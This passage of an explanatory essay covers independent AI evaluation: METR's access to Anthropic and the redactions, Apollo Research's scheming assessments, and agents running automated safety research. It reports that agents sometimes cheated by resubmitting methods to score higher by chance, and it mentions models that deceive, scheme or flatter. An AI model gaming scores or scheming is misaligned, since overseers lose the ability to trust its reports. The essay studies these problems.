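A developer can also let outsiders examine its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and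 model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested these terms within weeks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

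The public still learned something new from the assessment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. In a private version of the report that METR had read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

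According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Such tasks are the easiest to score. Like the company, a well-placed outsider may therefore have better evidence about some parts of AI research than about others, such as choosing good ideas.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders assessed areas such as deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and working alone on long tasks.

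Outside assessors also have preferred methods. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods, which for GPT-5 included METR's time horizon. METR also referred to its time-horizon estimates in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. This division of labour is sensible because specialists are usually better at their own subject than generalists, but a company that picks its assessors also picks much of what they will look for. Apollo's tests, for example, would probably not have caught the flattering ChatGPT update.

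SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR can publish a worrying finding but can't stop a release. Its findings can still change what a company writes. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of automated research and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines described in the review (METR, 2026).

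Comparison with an earlier METR exercise suggests that deeper access leads to more redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and apart from cases noted in the report, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment had many more redactions of important material. One possible reason is that the most informative evidence about a company's research is often what it most wants to keep from competitors.

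### Automated safety research

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, at least when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

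Chen and colleagues chose a scoring rule that made it hard to succeed by improving on only one benchmark. For each benchmark they calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score),

then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

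For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This is some of the best experimental evidence that developers should measure a danger in several ways. The agents' benchmarks were all existing ones.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher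 score by chance.

Chen and colleagues chose this kind of work partly because many of the faults already had public benchmarks. They acknowledge that new or rare faults often have none, which would leave the agents with "nothing to hill-climb against".

Somebody also has to decide which problems deserve attention, and models seem much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent most of the time, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

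TASTE also leaves out the hardest judgements. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68 per cent by having the researchers talk in pairs and keeping only strong preferences, and to 77 per cent by also requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. As with ReliableBench, these filters made the scoring more trustworthy by removing the cases that divide the judges. A proposal to study a danger that most experts have never considered might well be one of those cases.

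*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with what researchers later published, instead of asking experts. Agents read the literature up to 2025 in four areas, including code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They fell well short of matching the papers that came out in 2026, mainly because they were poor at turning a general direction into a concrete approach. But an excellent proposal on a subject that everybody neglects would score badly, because there would be no later paper for it to match. If research communities follow Abraham Kaplan's law and choose problems that suit the methods they already know, an agent trained to match them will do the same.

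Automation could shift effort towards faults that are easy to score or away from them. A safety team might have six people working on faults that have benchmarks and four on faults that don't. If agents took over the work of the six, the company could move those people to the neglected faults, raising the number working on them from four to ten. It could also keep the six where they are and have them run more agents, because each hour of their time would now produce more visible progress. The low price of agents makes the second choice tempting, but it is too early to know what companies will do.

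Chen and colleagues suggest having humans choose or build the benchmarks while AI agents search for methods. The choice of benchmark would then largely determine which faults get fixed, so choosing benchmarks for convenience would do more damage than it does now. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. This would make neglected faults easier to measure, which is probably the most direct remedy for the problem.

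*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if companies automate research that is hard to check, the research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, leaving a developer confident that an unsafe system is safe.

### What better evaluations cost

Evaluations designed from the risk tend to be slow and expensive, and a company should pay for one only if the result could change a decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, and it could apply safeguards for $3 million without further testing. A perfectly accurate trial costing $1 million would have a 70 per cent chance of showing that the safeguards were unnecessary, which would reduce the expected total to $1.9 million. But if the trial was too small to settle the question, as Active Site's was, the company would pay $4 million for the trial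 and the safeguards, and its release would be delayed for months.

New tests also make comparisons harder. A company that drops an old benchmark can no longer tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's, and two companies with custom tests can't easily compare their products. Some of the old comparisons were never valid, though. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A company can reduce the problem by running the old and new tests together for a while. If the recipe company gave its next three versions both the ingredient quiz and a dietitian's review, it would learn whether the quiz had ranked its assistants correctly.

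The most serious danger is that a company replaces a poor benchmark, which at least produces a figure that other people can recompute, with an opinion that nobody can check. The researchers in TASTE agreed barely half the time at first, so experts' views of a risk may differ a good deal. Readers of METR's November assessment have to take much of its reasoning on trust because they can't see the evidence.

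Experts can make their opinions easier to check by turning them into predictions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to forecast how their models will do on a test in the near future. Similarly, experts and forecasters predicted success rates before Active Site's trial, and the results showed that their figures were far too high. A vaguer prediction, such as that AI would help "somewhat", would have been hard to disprove.
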